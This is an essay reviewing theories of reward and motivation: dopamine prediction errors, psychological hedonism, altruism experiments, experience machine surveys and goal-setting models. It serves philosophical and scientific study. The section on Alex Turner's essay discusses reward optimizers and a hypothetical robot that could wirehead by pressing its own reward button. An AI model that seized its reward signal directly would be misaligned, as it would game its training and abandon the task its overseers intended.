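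An attraction to surprises could also lead away from the best reward. A man might have to choose between a bakery that always sells a pastry worth 7 and another that sells pastries worth 0 or 6 with equal probability. The second averages only 3, but half of its pastries are better than predicted, while the first bakery's never are. Schultz answers that the sight of the first bakery would itself cause a dopamine burst, in proportion to the 7 that it predicts, so the man would still go there. That seems right, but it means that he chooses the first bakery because he predicts more from it, and his attraction to surprises has little to do with the choice. Schultz says he will always go for good chocolate or guacamole, even when it is no better than predicted, and suggests that other neurons, which signal value directly, also attract animals to rewards.

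Even if people do chase these bursts, the process can stop too early. The woman who ate curry too often for her own good had settled where curry and sandwiches were each worth 4 to her. She would predict 4 and get 4 from either lunch, so neither would cause a burst or a dip. If she ate less curry for a week, her next curry would be better than predicted, and the burst would draw her back to eating too much of it.

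## Being shaped by reward and aiming at reward

Schultz proposes that dopamine bursts attract animals, so he treats reward as something they pursue as well as something that teaches them. Bentham similarly believed that whatever people do, they ultimately do it to get pleasure or avoid displeasure for themselves, a view philosophers call psychological hedonism. The view allows for other aims, but only as means to this one. A parent who gets up at three in the morning may want the baby to settle, but only for their own relief. Because the view covers all human action, a single act with a different ultimate aim would refute it.

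A hedonist in this sense aims at a feeling, which may not be a reward signal. De Font-Reaulx's dissertation, *The Pursuit of Value*, argues that equating the two is empirically implausible. But few people know that their brains contain reward signals, so someone who aims at reward will usually have to aim at the pleasure or relief that tends to come with it. Most of the evidence on whether people aim at reward is therefore evidence about hedonism.

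### The case for hedonism

People usually feel good when they get what they want, but this is poor evidence for hedonism, though it may be why many people find hedonism obvious. The good feeling can be an effect of getting what they want without being their aim, just as walking wears out shoes though nobody walks in order to wear them out.

The philosopher Peter Carruthers describes a better argument, which draws on the science of decision-making and which he goes on to reject. The version that Carruthers (2024), in *Peter Carruthers's "Human Motives"*, outlines has roughly these steps:

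1. People decide by imagining their options and responding to each with some pleasure or displeasure.
2. They choose the option with the best balance of pleasure over displeasure.
3. People ultimately want whatever they compare their options by.
4. Therefore, people ultimately want pleasure and the absence of displeasure.

The first two steps explain how people compare very different things. Someone who wants honey from a hive has to weigh a sweet taste against bee stings, and pleasure and pain give them a common scale. If the argument works, it rules out altruism, meaning concern for other people for their own sake. Someone who saves a stranger's life would do so only because they expect to feel good afterwards, or to feel bad if they don't.

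Carruthers accepts the first two steps for most decisions but disputes the third. A shopper may compare two bags of apples by the reading on a scale, but she wants the apples. Pressing on the scale to raise the reading would gain her nothing. If pleasure is like the reading, people can use it to decide without aiming at it.

### Butler's objection

Joseph Butler, an English bishop and philosopher, argued against hedonism in his *Fifteen Sermons* (1726). He claimed that many pleasures depend on the person already wanting something other than pleasure. A football fan enjoys her team's win because she wanted the team to win. Her neighbour, who doesn't care about football, hears the same score and feels nothing. If the fan had only ever wanted pleasure, the win would have given her none.

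The objection does not apply to every pleasure, since a warm bath or the smell of bread can please someone who wasn't wanting anything. The objection also leaves open why the fan wants her team to win. Perhaps she started following football because supporting a team looked like fun, and she would stop if it were no longer fun. Butler shows that people want things other than pleasure, but a hedonist can reply that they want those things only as a means to pleasure.

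Carruthers thinks Butler's order of explanation is wrong. According to *Pleasure and Desire*, to desire an outcome is to imagine it with pleasure as part of the imagining, so the desire for the win does not come before all pleasure. He rejects the common view that a pleasure is an experience one wants to continue. Someone who has just finished a tedious job is pleased to have finished it, but rarely wants to go on finishing it or start another.

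On Carruthers's account, the fan feels pleasure now, at the thought of the win, but she is attracted to the win itself. She need not be thinking about how she will feel on Saturday evening, so the account does not imply hedonism.

### Reinforced and pursued

The AI researcher Alex Turner (2022) draws a similar distinction for learning machines in *Reward is not the optimization target*. Turner's example is someone who goes for pizza with friends. The taste releases reward in the brain, and the reward strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to it, such as "the pizza shop is nearby" or "it'll be fun to see my friends". Reward doesn't by itself create thoughts about reward, but if the person had already been thinking "this pizza is going to be so rewarding", it would have strengthened that thought too, and over time they might have come to care about reward for its own sake.

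Turner counts an agent as a "reward optimizer" if it reliably chooses the reward without the task over the task without the reward. Offering a parent the pill that brings relief but leaves the baby crying is the same test. An agent can train for years and collect a great deal of reward without ever facing such a choice.

Computer scientists have proved that some learning procedures eventually find the policy that earns the most reward. Turner argues that this doesn't show that a good enough learner must end up as a reward optimiser, because the proofs assume the learner tries everything. If a very rewarding drug existed on the other side of the world, such a learner would eventually travel there to take it. A real learner would soon die if it tried every action at least once, so the proofs don't apply to real learners.

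He also considers a robot whose trainer presses a button to reward it for putting away rubbish. The robot realises that it could press the button itself. Researchers call it wireheading when an agent gets the reward signal directly, without doing what normally brings it. If the robot cares about putting away rubbish, Turner argues, it has a reason not to press the button, because pressing would make it care about the button instead and it would stop putting rubbish away. He thinks people avoid wireheading for the same reason. Someone who loves their dog can foresee that heroin might turn them into a person who forgets to feed it.

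One of Turner's comparisons is weaker. He asks why a robot that puts away rubbish in a blue room should come to aim at reward any more than at blue walls. But the robot could move to a green room and still get reward for its successes there. A learner that works in many settings therefore has more opportunity to connect success with reward than with the colour of a wall. Turner partly accepts this, since he grants that a broad range of tasks may strengthen thoughts about reward.

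In 2023 Turner added a note that his essay addresses model-free policy-gradient methods. These adjust the policy directly, so that actions followed by more reward become more likely. But people can also plan. Someone who has read that a drug produces a rush can plan to buy it without ever having felt the rush, so earlier reward need not have strengthened the thought of buying it.

A planner can aim at reward but doesn't have to. Suppose two parents have both learned from months of relief, and each thinks ahead about the pill. One predicts how much relief each option will bring, 5 for getting up and 8 for the pill, and takes the pill. The other predicts what will happen to the baby, scores a settled baby at 5 and a crying baby at −5, and gets up. Only the first parent represents relief as the goal.

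Model-free training can produce a network that uses reward to decide what to do. Suppose a network has to press one of two buttons, only one of which gives a reward, and the trainer sometimes swaps them. If the network receives a record of its recent rewards, it can learn to switch buttons after several failures, and will keep doing so after training stops. A network without this record can't do that. But the network with the record might still be using reward only as a clue to which button is the right one.

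Turner also concedes that most people, unless they were very hungry, would choose the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. That seems right, but a similar claim about babies seems wrong. People may aim at pleasure when they choose a dessert but at something else when they look after a child, in which case hedonism is false but describes a good part of life.

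Human evolution supports Turner's general point. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, but it did not produce people who want as many descendants as possible, as the popularity of contraception shows. So a process can select for something without its products wanting it. The comparison doesn't rule out that people want reward, however. Until recently nobody had any idea of genetic fitness, so nobody could have wanted it, whereas a toddler can notice that sweets are nice.

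### Electrodes, wanting and liking

In 1954 the psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner reported that rats would press a lever to send a brief electric current into their own brains. When the electrode was in certain places, the rats pressed hundreds of times an hour. Many people concluded that the rats were pressing for pleasure and that Olds and Milner had found the brain's pleasure centre. But as with the stimulation experiments that Schultz cites, the current may just have reinforced the pressing. It may also have given the rats an urge to press again without giving them any pleasure.

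People can describe what the current feels like. In an unpublished draft, *Liking versus Wanting*, Carruthers summarises cases from 1972 and 1986 in which patients had electrodes near the striatum and a button to control them. They pressed it almost continually, sometimes to the exclusion of everything else. According to later reviews, they showed little sign of enjoyment and mainly felt a brute urge to press again. This is weak evidence because it reinterprets a few old cases. The cases also don't show that people will work to stimulate their dopamine neurons in particular, because an electrode affects whatever cells and fibres are near it.

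Berridge and Robinson (2016), in *Liking, Wanting, and the Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction*, review better evidence for separating the urge from the pleasure. They measure a rat's pleasure, or "liking", by its facial expressions. Sweet tastes make rats move their tongues rhythmically, and bitter tastes make them gape. Human babies and apes have similar expressions. "Wanting" is the pull of a reward or a cue for it, and it can operate without a conscious plan to get the reward.

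In 1989 researchers destroyed nearly all the dopamine in rats' brains, expecting the rats to enjoy sugar less. The rats stopped looking for food and eating it, but when they tasted sugar, their facial expressions showed that they liked it as much as normal. In a later experiment, electrical stimulation of the dopamine system made rats eat four times as much without enjoying the food any more. In people, too, drugs that suppress dopamine signalling can reduce the desire for more cocaine or amphetamine without reducing the pleasure people report from taking it.

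Pleasure seems to depend on smaller brain areas than wanting does. In the nucleus accumbens, only about a tenth of the volume can increase liking when researchers stimulate it with opioids, while the rest can increase only wanting.

Addiction shows why these findings matter for hedonism. Berridge and Robinson argue that repeated drug use can make the dopamine system more reactive to drug cues for years. On their account, addicts can feel strong urges for a drug they no longer expect to enjoy much, long after any withdrawal symptoms have passed. If an addict plans an evening around getting such a drug, pleasure doesn't appear to be the aim.

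A hedonist can answer that the addict wants relief from the urge. That is probably true of some addicts, but Butler's objection still applies. The relief depends on an urge to take the drug, and an addict who had wanted only pleasure and relief would have had no such urge. The hedonist would have to explain the urge, which Berridge and Robinson attribute to changes in the dopamine system.

### A cue for a disgusting taste

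Wanting can also appear before an animal has had any chance to learn that it will like something. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, showed this with very salty water. (This is Mike Robinson; Berridge's co-author on the review is Terry Robinson.)

Whenever one metal lever came out of the wall with a sound, a tube squirted salt solution about three times as salty as seawater into a rat's mouth. Another lever, on the opposite wall, was followed by sugar water, and a third by nothing. The rats soon learned to nibble the sugar lever and turn away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the far wall. After at least 50 pairings, the experimenters gave the rats injections that made their bodies react as if they were dangerously short of sodium, a state none of the rats had been in before.

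The next day the salt lever came out with no salt. The rats went to it within seconds of its first appearance and sniffed, nibbled and grasped it. They pressed it over 1,000 per cent more than on any earlier day. Their behaviour towards the other two levers didn't change, so they had not simply become more excitable. When their sodium levels returned to normal several days later, the salt lever lost much of its attraction.

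The simple learning rule can't explain this. If each squirt was worth −1, after 50 pairings the lever had a value close to −1. Only a pleasant taste of salt could have started to raise it, but the rats hadn't tasted salt in their new state. They must have kept some record that salt followed the lever, and combined it with their current need for it.

The rats can still be described as reward learners if the reward depends on the state of the body. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) adds to a reward learner a measure of how far the body is from its ideal state. Suppose, for illustration, that a squirt supplies 4 units of sodium. If a rat is 6 units short, the squirt reduces the gap to 2, so the reward is 4. If the rat is short of nothing, the squirt creates a gap of 4, so the reward is −4. A rat that had stored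 only −4 for the lever would still stay away from it after becoming 6 units short, but a rat that had stored "salt is coming" could work out that salt was now worth 4.

It is harder to say whether the rats were after pleasure. They had no memory of enjoying such salty water, so they were not trying to repeat a pleasure. But towards the end of the lever's appearances, over 80 per cent of them made the faces that rats make when they taste something nice. The thought of salt, or a rat's equivalent of a thought, may have become pleasant as soon as their bodies needed salt. That would fit Carruthers's view that the brain takes the state of the body into account when it evaluates food and drink. It gives less support to hedonism, because a hedonist must hold that the rats wanted the salt for the sake of the pleasure.

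### Helping when escape is easy

The psychologist Daniel Batson found a way to give people a choice that rats can't be asked to make, between relief for themselves and help for someone else. In 1981 he and his colleagues had 44 women students watch a young woman called Elaine, who appeared to be getting electric shocks and finding them very unpleasant. The students could then offer to take her place. Half knew they would have to keep watching if they didn't. The others had already seen all they were required to see and could leave.

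In-Mind's *Altruism* explains that if people help in order to end their own distress at seeing someone suffer, they should help less when they can escape that distress by walking out, but that if they want the other person's suffering to stop, walking out achieves nothing. Walking out therefore has the same role as the parent's pill.

Batson's team also varied how much the students felt for Elaine by leading half of them to believe that her values and interests were like their own. Each of the four groups had 11 students.

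| Elaine seemed | Took her place when leaving was easy | Took her place when leaving was hard |
|---|---|---|
| Unlike the student | 18% | 64% |
| Like the student | 91% | 82% |

The students who had little in common with Elaine were much less likely to help when they could easily leave, as a hedonist would predict. An easy exit made no such difference to those who felt close to her. The groups were tiny, so 18 per cent is two people, but the gap between two out of eleven and ten out of eleven is large.

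Leaving the room doesn't end every unpleasant feeling, though, and a student may expect to feel guilty on the bus home. Batson and Shaw (1991) point out that even people who give up their place in a lifeboat may be trying to avoid guilt and shame, or hoping for praise or a reward in heaven. In other experiments, Batson's team gave people a good excuse not to help, such as the news that most others had refused. Those who felt strongly for the person in need mostly helped anyway.

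The psychologist Robert Cialdini offered a different explanation, which EBSCO's *Altruism, cooperation, and empathy* calls negative-state relief. Seeing someone suffer makes people sad, and they help to cheer themselves up. Leaving wouldn't cheer them up, so being able to leave easily wouldn't make them help less. In 1987 Cialdini and his colleagues gave some volunteers a fake drug that would supposedly keep their mood from changing for a while. Even those who felt strongly for the person in need then helped less. In 1989 Batson's team instead led people to expect that something else would soon lift their mood. By Cialdini's explanation they should have helped less, but those who felt strongly for the person in need helped just as much.

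Cialdini and others later suggested that most helping comes from a sense of "oneness", in which helpers see something of themselves in the other person (University of Minnesota Libraries, *Understanding Altruism*). If so, Batson's students may not have been acting purely for Elaine's sake. But this explanation doesn't support hedonism either. A student who takes the shocks because she sees herself in Elaine is trying to protect a self that includes Elaine, which is different from trying to feel better.

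A review of *The Moral Psychology Handbook* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews suggests that the empirical case for egoism, the broader view that people ultimately seek only their own benefit, may be "null". That is fair for these experiments, since none of them produced a result that only egoism could explain. They haven't proved that altruism exists, because a hedonist can always propose another hidden feeling, just as an economist can add another kind of regret. But each proposal implies its own prediction, and the predictions about escape, excuses and mood have mostly failed.

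### The experience machine

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a version of the pill that covers a whole life, a machine that could give people any experiences they wanted. Someone floating in its tank would believe they were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick expected nearly everyone to refuse to plug in for life, and concluded that people care about more than how their lives feel from the inside.

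Most people do refuse. When the philosopher Dan Weijers put Nozick's case to 79 people, only 16 per cent said they would plug in. But those who refused may have had reasons unrelated to reality, such as fear that the machine would break down, duties to their families, or a preference for the life they already have.

De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, tested the last of these by turning the case round. He asked students to imagine learning that their whole life so far had taken place in such a machine, and to choose whether to leave it. Three groups of 24 got different information about their real life:

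| Real life outside the machine | Would stay in the machine |
|---|---|
| Prisoner in a maximum-security prison | 87% |
| No description | 46% |
| Multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% |

The Monaco answers are the most surprising. A student who wanted only pleasure would presumably leave for Monaco, and so would one who wanted contact with reality. Half of the students chose to stay, so something else must have mattered, probably attachment to the life they knew. De Brigard concluded that people refuse Nozick's machine largely because they prefer to keep things as they are. But this preference also affects his reversed case, where it favours staying in the machine.

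In 2014 Weijers tried to remove it. His 82 participants advised a stranger, Boris, who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and had enjoyed the machine far more. This time about 55 per cent chose the machine. Judging by Weijers's comparisons with intermediate versions, roughly 16 percentage points of the change came from removing distractions such as doubts about the technology, 12 from choosing for a stranger, and 12 from dividing Boris's past equally between the two.

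In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Rowland (2017) noticed that Boris's two lives were not equally pleasant. Someone could value reality and still think that a much happier life in the machine was better overall. De Brigard's results fit this, since far more students stayed in the machine to avoid prison than to avoid Monaco. Rowland therefore told 81 people that Boris would be equally happy either way. If happiness were all that mattered to them, they should have been indifferent, and about half should have chosen each life. 73 chose reality. Only one of the 73 indicated that it made no difference, and most gave reasons that treated reality as mattering in itself.

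Many people who choose reality over an experience machine may do so partly because they do not want to leave other people. *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018) reports that 42 per cent of 140 people would accept a permanent place in a machine much more enjoyable than ordinary life. When the scenario added that all their friends and family had already plugged into their own machines, 68 per cent of another 101 people would accept.

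These answers are only limited evidence about motivation. Weijers and Rowland asked what would be best for Boris, or for the participant, which is a question about well-being. A smoker can sincerely believe that it would be best to quit while reaching for a cigarette. The scenarios in these surveys were also hypothetical, and people aren't always good at predicting what they would do.

A hedonist can also say that the thought of Nozick's machine is unpleasant, and that people refuse it to get rid of that thought. But this replaces the claim that people always choose the option they expect to bring them the most pleasure over their lives with the claim that they choose the option that feels best when they imagine it. The first claim implies that most people would accept the machine if they believed it worked, so the surveys count against it. The surveys are consistent with the second claim,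 since people may well refuse a machine that feels bad to imagine. And someone who recoils from the machine because it would take them away from their children is thinking of their children, and feels bad at the thought of losing them, but is not aiming at a pleasant feeling.

### Feelings as readings of value

Carruthers's own theory is of this second kind. He holds that pleasure and displeasure guide nearly all decisions by representing things as good or bad. When someone eats a ripe strawberry, the pleasure represents the taste as good to some degree, much as vision represents the strawberry as red. When someone thinks about saving a drowning stranger, the pleasure in the thought represents the rescue as a good thing to do, and they act because it seems good to them.

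Representations can be wrong, so pleasure must represent something it can be right or wrong about. Carruthers suggests that this is adaptive value, meaning what tended to promote the survival and reproduction of a creature and its relatives. People don't think of it in those terms when they find that strawberries taste nice.

Some philosophers hold the opposing theory that pleasure is a command. On this theory, a pleasant experience contains the instruction "more of this!", where "this" is the experience itself, and an unpleasant one contains "less of this!". Carruthers (2023) points out in *On Valence* that if pleasure and displeasure were also the basis of all decisions, every decision would aim at getting or avoiding some experience, and psychological hedonism would be true after all.

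He argues that the command theory is at best incomplete. Pleasure reliably carries information about what is good for the creature, and this explains why creatures came to use it when they decide and learn. Surges of fear or hunger include urges to act, but he thinks those urges are separate from the pleasant or unpleasant part. But he allows that pleasure might both carry information and give a command, as a shout of "Fire!" does. If so, showing that it carries information wouldn't refute hedonism.

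The most serious difficulty for Carruthers, which he raised himself in *Liking versus Wanting*, is that people can want something without liking it. An addict can make elaborate plans to get a drug while expecting no pleasure from it and seeing nothing good about taking it. If people decide by imagining their options and choosing the most pleasant, it's hard to see how the addict decides to get the drug. Carruthers gives a milder example from his own life. He plays solitaire as a break from writing, decides that this game is the last, and then finds himself starting another, although he is bored and doesn't dread going back to work.

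He argues that habit won't explain these cases, because an addict who normally injects a drug will snort it if that's the only way to get it. He suggests a second route to action, in which part of the brain's reward system sets up a goal directly, without any feeling about the outcome. The person then plans how to reach it in the ordinary way. This seems a reasonable repair, but it leaves open how many goals arise without anticipated pleasure. Addiction and solitaire may be rare exceptions, or people may do a lot of things this way and suppose afterwards that they expected to enjoy them.

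### Reward as evidence

Carruthers's theory is about feelings, and De Font-Reaulx holds a similar view about reward signals. He thinks they are evidence about basic value, and he calls this view evidentialism. His main argument for it is that the alternatives have implausible consequences. If people were trying to maximise the signals that food, sex and safety produce from birth, then science and love would only be ways of getting more of those signals, and the best possible life would consist of pressing a button that produced them. Yet people think that someone who scrolls compulsively through bad news all night has a problem, and they can resist the urge to scroll when they think about it.

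On de Font-Reaulx's account, pressing the button makes no sense. He compares an artificial reward signal to an optical illusion. A stick half in water looks bent, but a person who knows about refraction doesn't try to straighten it. Similarly, someone who knows that a pleasant signal comes from an electrode has no reason to think that anything good has happened. Pressing the button again would only create more misleading evidence, as the shopper does when she presses her thumb on the scale. People can also correct a signal by reasoning, as when someone wants a doughnut less after reading that it contains 600 calories.

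The learning rule needs hardly any change. Suppose an evening with friends has a basic value of 3, and four such evenings produce signals of 2, 4, 1 and 5. The signals are unreliable, but they average 3, so a learner that uses them in the ordinary way will end up close to the right estimate. De Font-Reaulx points out that this works only if the errors cancel. If basic value depends on eating healthily but the signal responds to sugar, the signals may average 5 for a food with a basic value of 1, and more experience will then make the learner more confident in the wrong estimate.

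It is difficult to say what an inaccurate estimate of basic value misrepresents. De Font-Reaulx defines basic value by its role in the mind, as the represented quantity that regulates how strongly a person is motivated. He imagines Kurt, who tries to maximise holiness. We can explain everything Kurt does by his estimates of how holy things are, even if nothing is holy. De Font-Reaulx treats it as a further question whether anything makes such estimates accurate.

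But evidence can mislead people only if there is a fact for them to be wrong about. If nothing is holy, a button that makes Kurt feel the presence of holiness is no more misleading than a cathedral that does the same. A defender can reply that Kurt believes holiness is real and doesn't believe buttons produce it, which is enough to explain why he won't press the button. That seems right, but explaining his refusal by his beliefs doesn't show that his reward signals were ever evidence of anything.

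There is also a simpler explanation of why people resist the button. Someone who stops scrolling at midnight may have learned that sleep, a clear head and the respect of their colleagues are rewarding too. They would then be weighing some rewards against others, which doesn't require a hidden quantity that all of them indicate. Separating the two explanations would take a case in which a person gives up a reward only because they have learned that its source is fake, and would lose nothing else by keeping it. Rowland's survey comes close, since Boris would be equally happy in the machine, but its respondents gave advice rather than making a choice.

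The patients with electrodes are also hard to reconcile with evidentialism, because they kept pressing the button even though they knew that they were producing the current themselves. De Font-Reaulx claims only that a rational agent wouldn't do this, and he can reply that an illusion may look the same even to someone who knows about it. But people who know that a stick in water only looks bent don't keep trying to straighten it, whereas the patients kept acting on a reward they knew they were producing artificially.

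## Where human goals come from

An electrode can deliver a reward signal directly, but outside the laboratory the brain has to treat an event, such as a taste, a hug or a win for one's team, as rewarding. Unless something explains why some events are rewarding and others aren't, the claim that people maximise reward explains little about their motives. *Where does value come from?* (Juechems and Summerfield, 2019) calls this problem the reward paradox. A program that learns to play Ms. Pac-Man receives a numerical score under rules fixed by the game's designers, but nobody assigns points in nature. The taste of an apple and the warmth of an embrace reach a person through the senses like everything else, so the person's own brain has to turn them into rewards.

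### Innate rewards and later attachments

The simplest answer is that natural selection gave humans a fixed list of goals. Rigoli (2026), in *On the origin of the reward function*, counts food, water, sex and the avoidance of pain as innate goals for practically everyone. There is also good evidence that curiosity and a need for company are innate, since very young children in every culture researchers have studied seek bonds with adults and try to collaborate with them.

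Money and football are not on the list. People may want money only as a means to things that are, such as food and shelter. Rigoli asks whether learning can also create new ends, things that people want for their own sake. In the usual experiment, a light comes on before food arrives, and rats later press a lever just to turn on the light. But they may press it because the light still makes them expect food. In 2005 John Parkinson and colleagues tested this by putting rats off the sugar water that a cue had predicted. The rats still pressed a lever for the cue, so they apparently wanted it for its own sake.

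Rigoli suggests that shortcuts such as wanting money for its own sake save effort. A chess player can't trace every move through to checkmate, and a shopper can't trace every pound through to a future meal. Money leads to good things almost everywhere, so it is easier just to want it. However, animals gradually stop working for a cue if food never follows it again, whereas people seem to acquire most of their ethical values by the end of adolescence and keep them for decades. Rigoli also admits that nobody has tested how an abstract value, such as respect for tradition, could develop from rewards for particular sights and sounds.

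In *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, slides for a 2026 talk, the philosopher and psychiatrist Chandra Sripada describes a more flexible process, using the example of a fan of the Detroit Lions, an American football team. As a child, the fan finds it rewarding to be with Dad and friends and to watch athletic feats. The child becomes attached to the team that these experiences have in common, and the team itself then becomes a source of reward signals. This would explain why the fan still cares about the score when watching alone. It is less clear why the child became attached to the team and not to the sofa or the crisps, which were also there every Sunday. Without a rule for which things become rewarding in this way, a theorist could explain any attachment after the fact by finding an innate reward that occurred alongside it.

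Sripada argues that attachments are learned, but that their innate basis cannot be learned. Suppose an animal's reward function gives 10 for cheese and 0 for grapes. The animal may take grapes by accident, or because it doesn't know where the cheese is. But the more it learns, the more reliably it will choose cheese. No experience can teach it that grapes deserve the 10, because it judges every experience by how much cheese it gets. Sripada concludes that an agent with a bad reward function of this kind would not be morally responsible for the bad things it did.

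The argument rules out one kind of learning, but a reward function can change in other ways. Puberty changes what people find rewarding, and Berridge and Robinson's work suggests that repeated drug use can too. Neither change happens because the new rewards did well by the standard of the old ones.

### Distance from a set point

Juechems and Summerfield start from the idea that can explain why rats short of sodium wanted salt, which is that reward comes from getting closer to a desired state. In the 1940s the psychologist Clark Hull had argued that animals act to reduce imbalances such as hunger and cold. In the modern version, each need has a set point, and

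reward = distance from the set points before − distance after

Suppose a hiker is 3 units short of food and 4 units short of water. If food and water are perpendicular axes, her distance from the set points is √(3² + 4²), or 5. Each glass of water supplies 1 unit.

| Glass of water | Distance before | Distance after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 4.24 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 4.24 | 3.61 | 0.64 |
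| 3 | 3.61 | 3.16 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 3.16 | 3.00 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 3.00 | 3.16 | −0.16 |

The first glass is worth more than four times as much as the fourth. After the fourth she is no longer thirsty, so another glass is worth nothing if her body gets rid of the surplus easily, and less than nothing if it doesn't. Later glasses are worth less because hunger makes up more and more of the remaining distance, not because the formula has a separate rule for them. If she had been thirsty but not hungry, each of the first four glasses would have been worth 1.

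Laboratory experiments tend to hide this pattern. Researchers usually test a monkey while it is thirsty and stop when it no longer wants to work, so each drop of juice seems equally rewarding.

On this account, the hiker can't get more than 2 in total from water. If she made herself thirsty again by running in the sun, she would lose as much on the run as she regained by drinking. The theory therefore gives her no reason to eat salted peanuts to enjoy a beer, yet people do this. Juechems and Summerfield accept that some behaviour has little to do with set points. Animals keep eating after experimenters put food directly into their stomachs, and people have an extra bite of dessert when they are full.

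An animal may also have to learn how its needs change the value of a reward. Rigoli describes a 1992 experiment by Bernard Balleine, in which hungry rats learned to press a lever for food. Balleine then fed some of them until they were full and tested all of them with a lever that brought nothing. The full rats pressed as often as the hungry ones. They slowed down only when pressing brought food again and they could learn what it was like to eat it when full. By contrast, the rats in Robinson and Berridge's experiment wanted salt the first time they were short of it, so different needs may affect reward in different ways.

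Juechems and Summerfield extend the theory to goals that have nothing to do with the body. If a school student chose a career by working out which would bring the most reward, she would have to compare more futures than she could manage. They suggest that she instead picks one state, such as being a lawyer, and then tries to reduce her distance from it. To be a lawyer she has to get into law school, and to get in she has to pass her exams, so she stays in tonight to study.

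Their evidence for such set points is mixed. A 1997 study of New York taxi drivers found that they tended to go home once they had earned a certain amount, even on days when customers were plentiful. But the economist Henry Farber later found in a much larger set of taxi records that drivers mostly worked longer when they could earn more. In a brain-imaging experiment, people stocked a virtual zoo with lions and elephants. Their choices depended both on how many animals were on offer and on which species the zoo lacked, and activity in part of the prefrontal cortex tracked how far each choice reduced the imbalance. However, the experimenters paid according to the scarcer species, so that two lions and six elephants earned 2, which meant that people made money by keeping a balance.

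### Success as a reward

Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning*, provide better evidence that goals produce reward. They describe someone who orders chocolate ice cream, thinking that the only other flavour is vanilla, and then notices pistachio, which they like even more. The chocolate is the same as before but less satisfying. Molinaro and Collins propose that people add a bonus for having chosen the best option:

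reward = ω × success + (1 − ω) × outcome

Success is 1 if the person got the best option available and 0 if not, and ω (omega) is the weight they give to success. In a rival theory, range adaptation, people rescale each outcome according to the best and worst outcomes in its set.

To compare the theories, they had 50 people learn about two sets of three symbols. In each set, one symbol gave about 14 points, one about 50 and one about 86. Sometimes all three symbols in a set appeared together, and sometimes only two did. In pairs, the first set's middle symbol always appeared with the 14-point symbol, and the second set's always appeared with the 86-point symbol. Under range adaptation, both middle symbols are worth (50 − 14) / (86 − 14), or 0.5. Now suppose ω is 0.5 and 50 points count as an outcome of 0.5. The first middle symbol is worth 0.75 when it is the best option shown and 0.25 when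 it isn't. The second is never the best option shown, so it is always worth 0.25.

When participants later chose between the two middle symbols, they picked the first 76 per cent of the time, although both gave the same reward. Two further groups, of 55 and 50 people, showed the same pattern.

A preference for success can also lead people to choose worse options. Molinaro and Collins reanalysed an experiment with 800 people, in which one symbol had a 25 per cent chance of giving 10 points and another had a 75 per cent chance of giving 1 point. The first was worth 2.5 points on average and the second 0.75. But the first had been the worse symbol in its original pair, and the second had been the better symbol in a different pair. When the two appeared together, participants chose the more valuable symbol only 42 per cent of the time, so they can't have been learning from the points alone.

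Range adaptation can also explain that result, and it fitted one of the earlier data sets slightly better, though the new experiment is harder to explain that way. But in all these experiments the goal came with the task, since anyone choosing between symbols for points will probably try to find the best one. The results therefore show that reaching a goal can be rewarding, but not how people come to have the goal.

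Juechems and Summerfield face the same problem in explaining why the student chooses to become a lawyer. In standard reinforcement learning, she would choose it for the reward it would bring. But if reward is progress towards a goal, that explanation is circular, because the reward depends on her already having the goal. They suggest that simple needs lead to more complex goals and that other goals come from friends and advertising, but they admit that they don't know how people compute goals.

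### Choosing goals for the surprise

Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, proposes a rule for choosing goals. His learner can make any situation its goal, and gets a reward of 1 only when it is there. If it chose whichever goal would bring the most reward, it would pick the easiest one again and again, like someone who solves the same crossword every morning. Gershman suggests that it instead picks the goal with the largest expected sum of prediction errors:

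error₁ + γ × error₂ + γ² × error₃ + … = V − V̂

V is the value the learner would get by pursuing the goal, and V̂ is its current estimate of that value. The sum simplifies because each later estimate is added once as a new expectation and subtracted once as a prediction, which leaves the total reward minus the learner's initial estimate.

Suppose a woman is choosing between three crosswords:

| Crossword | V | V̂ | V − V̂ |
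|---|---|---|---|
| An easy one, of a kind she knows well | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| A harder one that she could probably solve | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| One in a language she can't read | 0 | 0 | 0 |

She chooses the harder one. Once she has solved a dozen like it, V and V̂ may both be 0.9, and crosswords of that kind no longer attract her. Schultz also thinks that people pursue outcomes that are better than predicted, but in his account the surprises lead them to larger rewards, whereas in Gershman's, expected surprise determines what counts as a reward.

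It is unclear how the woman could use this rule. To know that V is 0.6, she would need a better estimate than her own, and if she had one, she would presumably correct V̂ and the difference would disappear. Gershman assumes that V̂ stays fixed, or changes slowly, while the learner adds up the errors. The woman may remember that puzzles that look slightly too hard usually go better than she fears, but the theory would then have to explain how she applies that memory of past surprises to a new puzzle.

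The rule also seems wrong for people's deepest attachments. A parent who knows exactly how it feels to settle the baby has a V − V̂ of 0, so under the rule they should lose interest. Gershman therefore allows a mixture of value and expected surprise, αV + (1 − α)(V − V̂), where α is the weight on value. With α = 0.3, a goal that holds no more surprises keeps 30 per cent of its original value. This makes the theory more realistic, but a theorist can now adjust α to fit either a hobby that someone drops or a child they go on loving.

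Gershman cites several findings that fit the theory. In a gambling task, people's moment-to-moment happiness depends strongly on recent prediction errors. People also often prefer a rising series of payments to a falling one, even when the rising one pays less in total. But neither finding is about how people choose goals, and he leaves it to future experiments to test whether the theory predicts those choices.

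He also describes experiments by Junyi Chu and Laura Schulz (2023) that bear more directly on the question. They took four- and five-year-olds into a room with pencils attached to the wall, some within easy reach and some so high that the children had to jump for them. Most children who were told to fetch a pencil took one they could reach, while those invited to play a game to get the pencil tended to jump for a high one. In another experiment, a box of stickers lay at the end of a spiral marked on the floor. All the children told to fetch the stickers walked straight to the box, but most of those invited to play followed the spiral.

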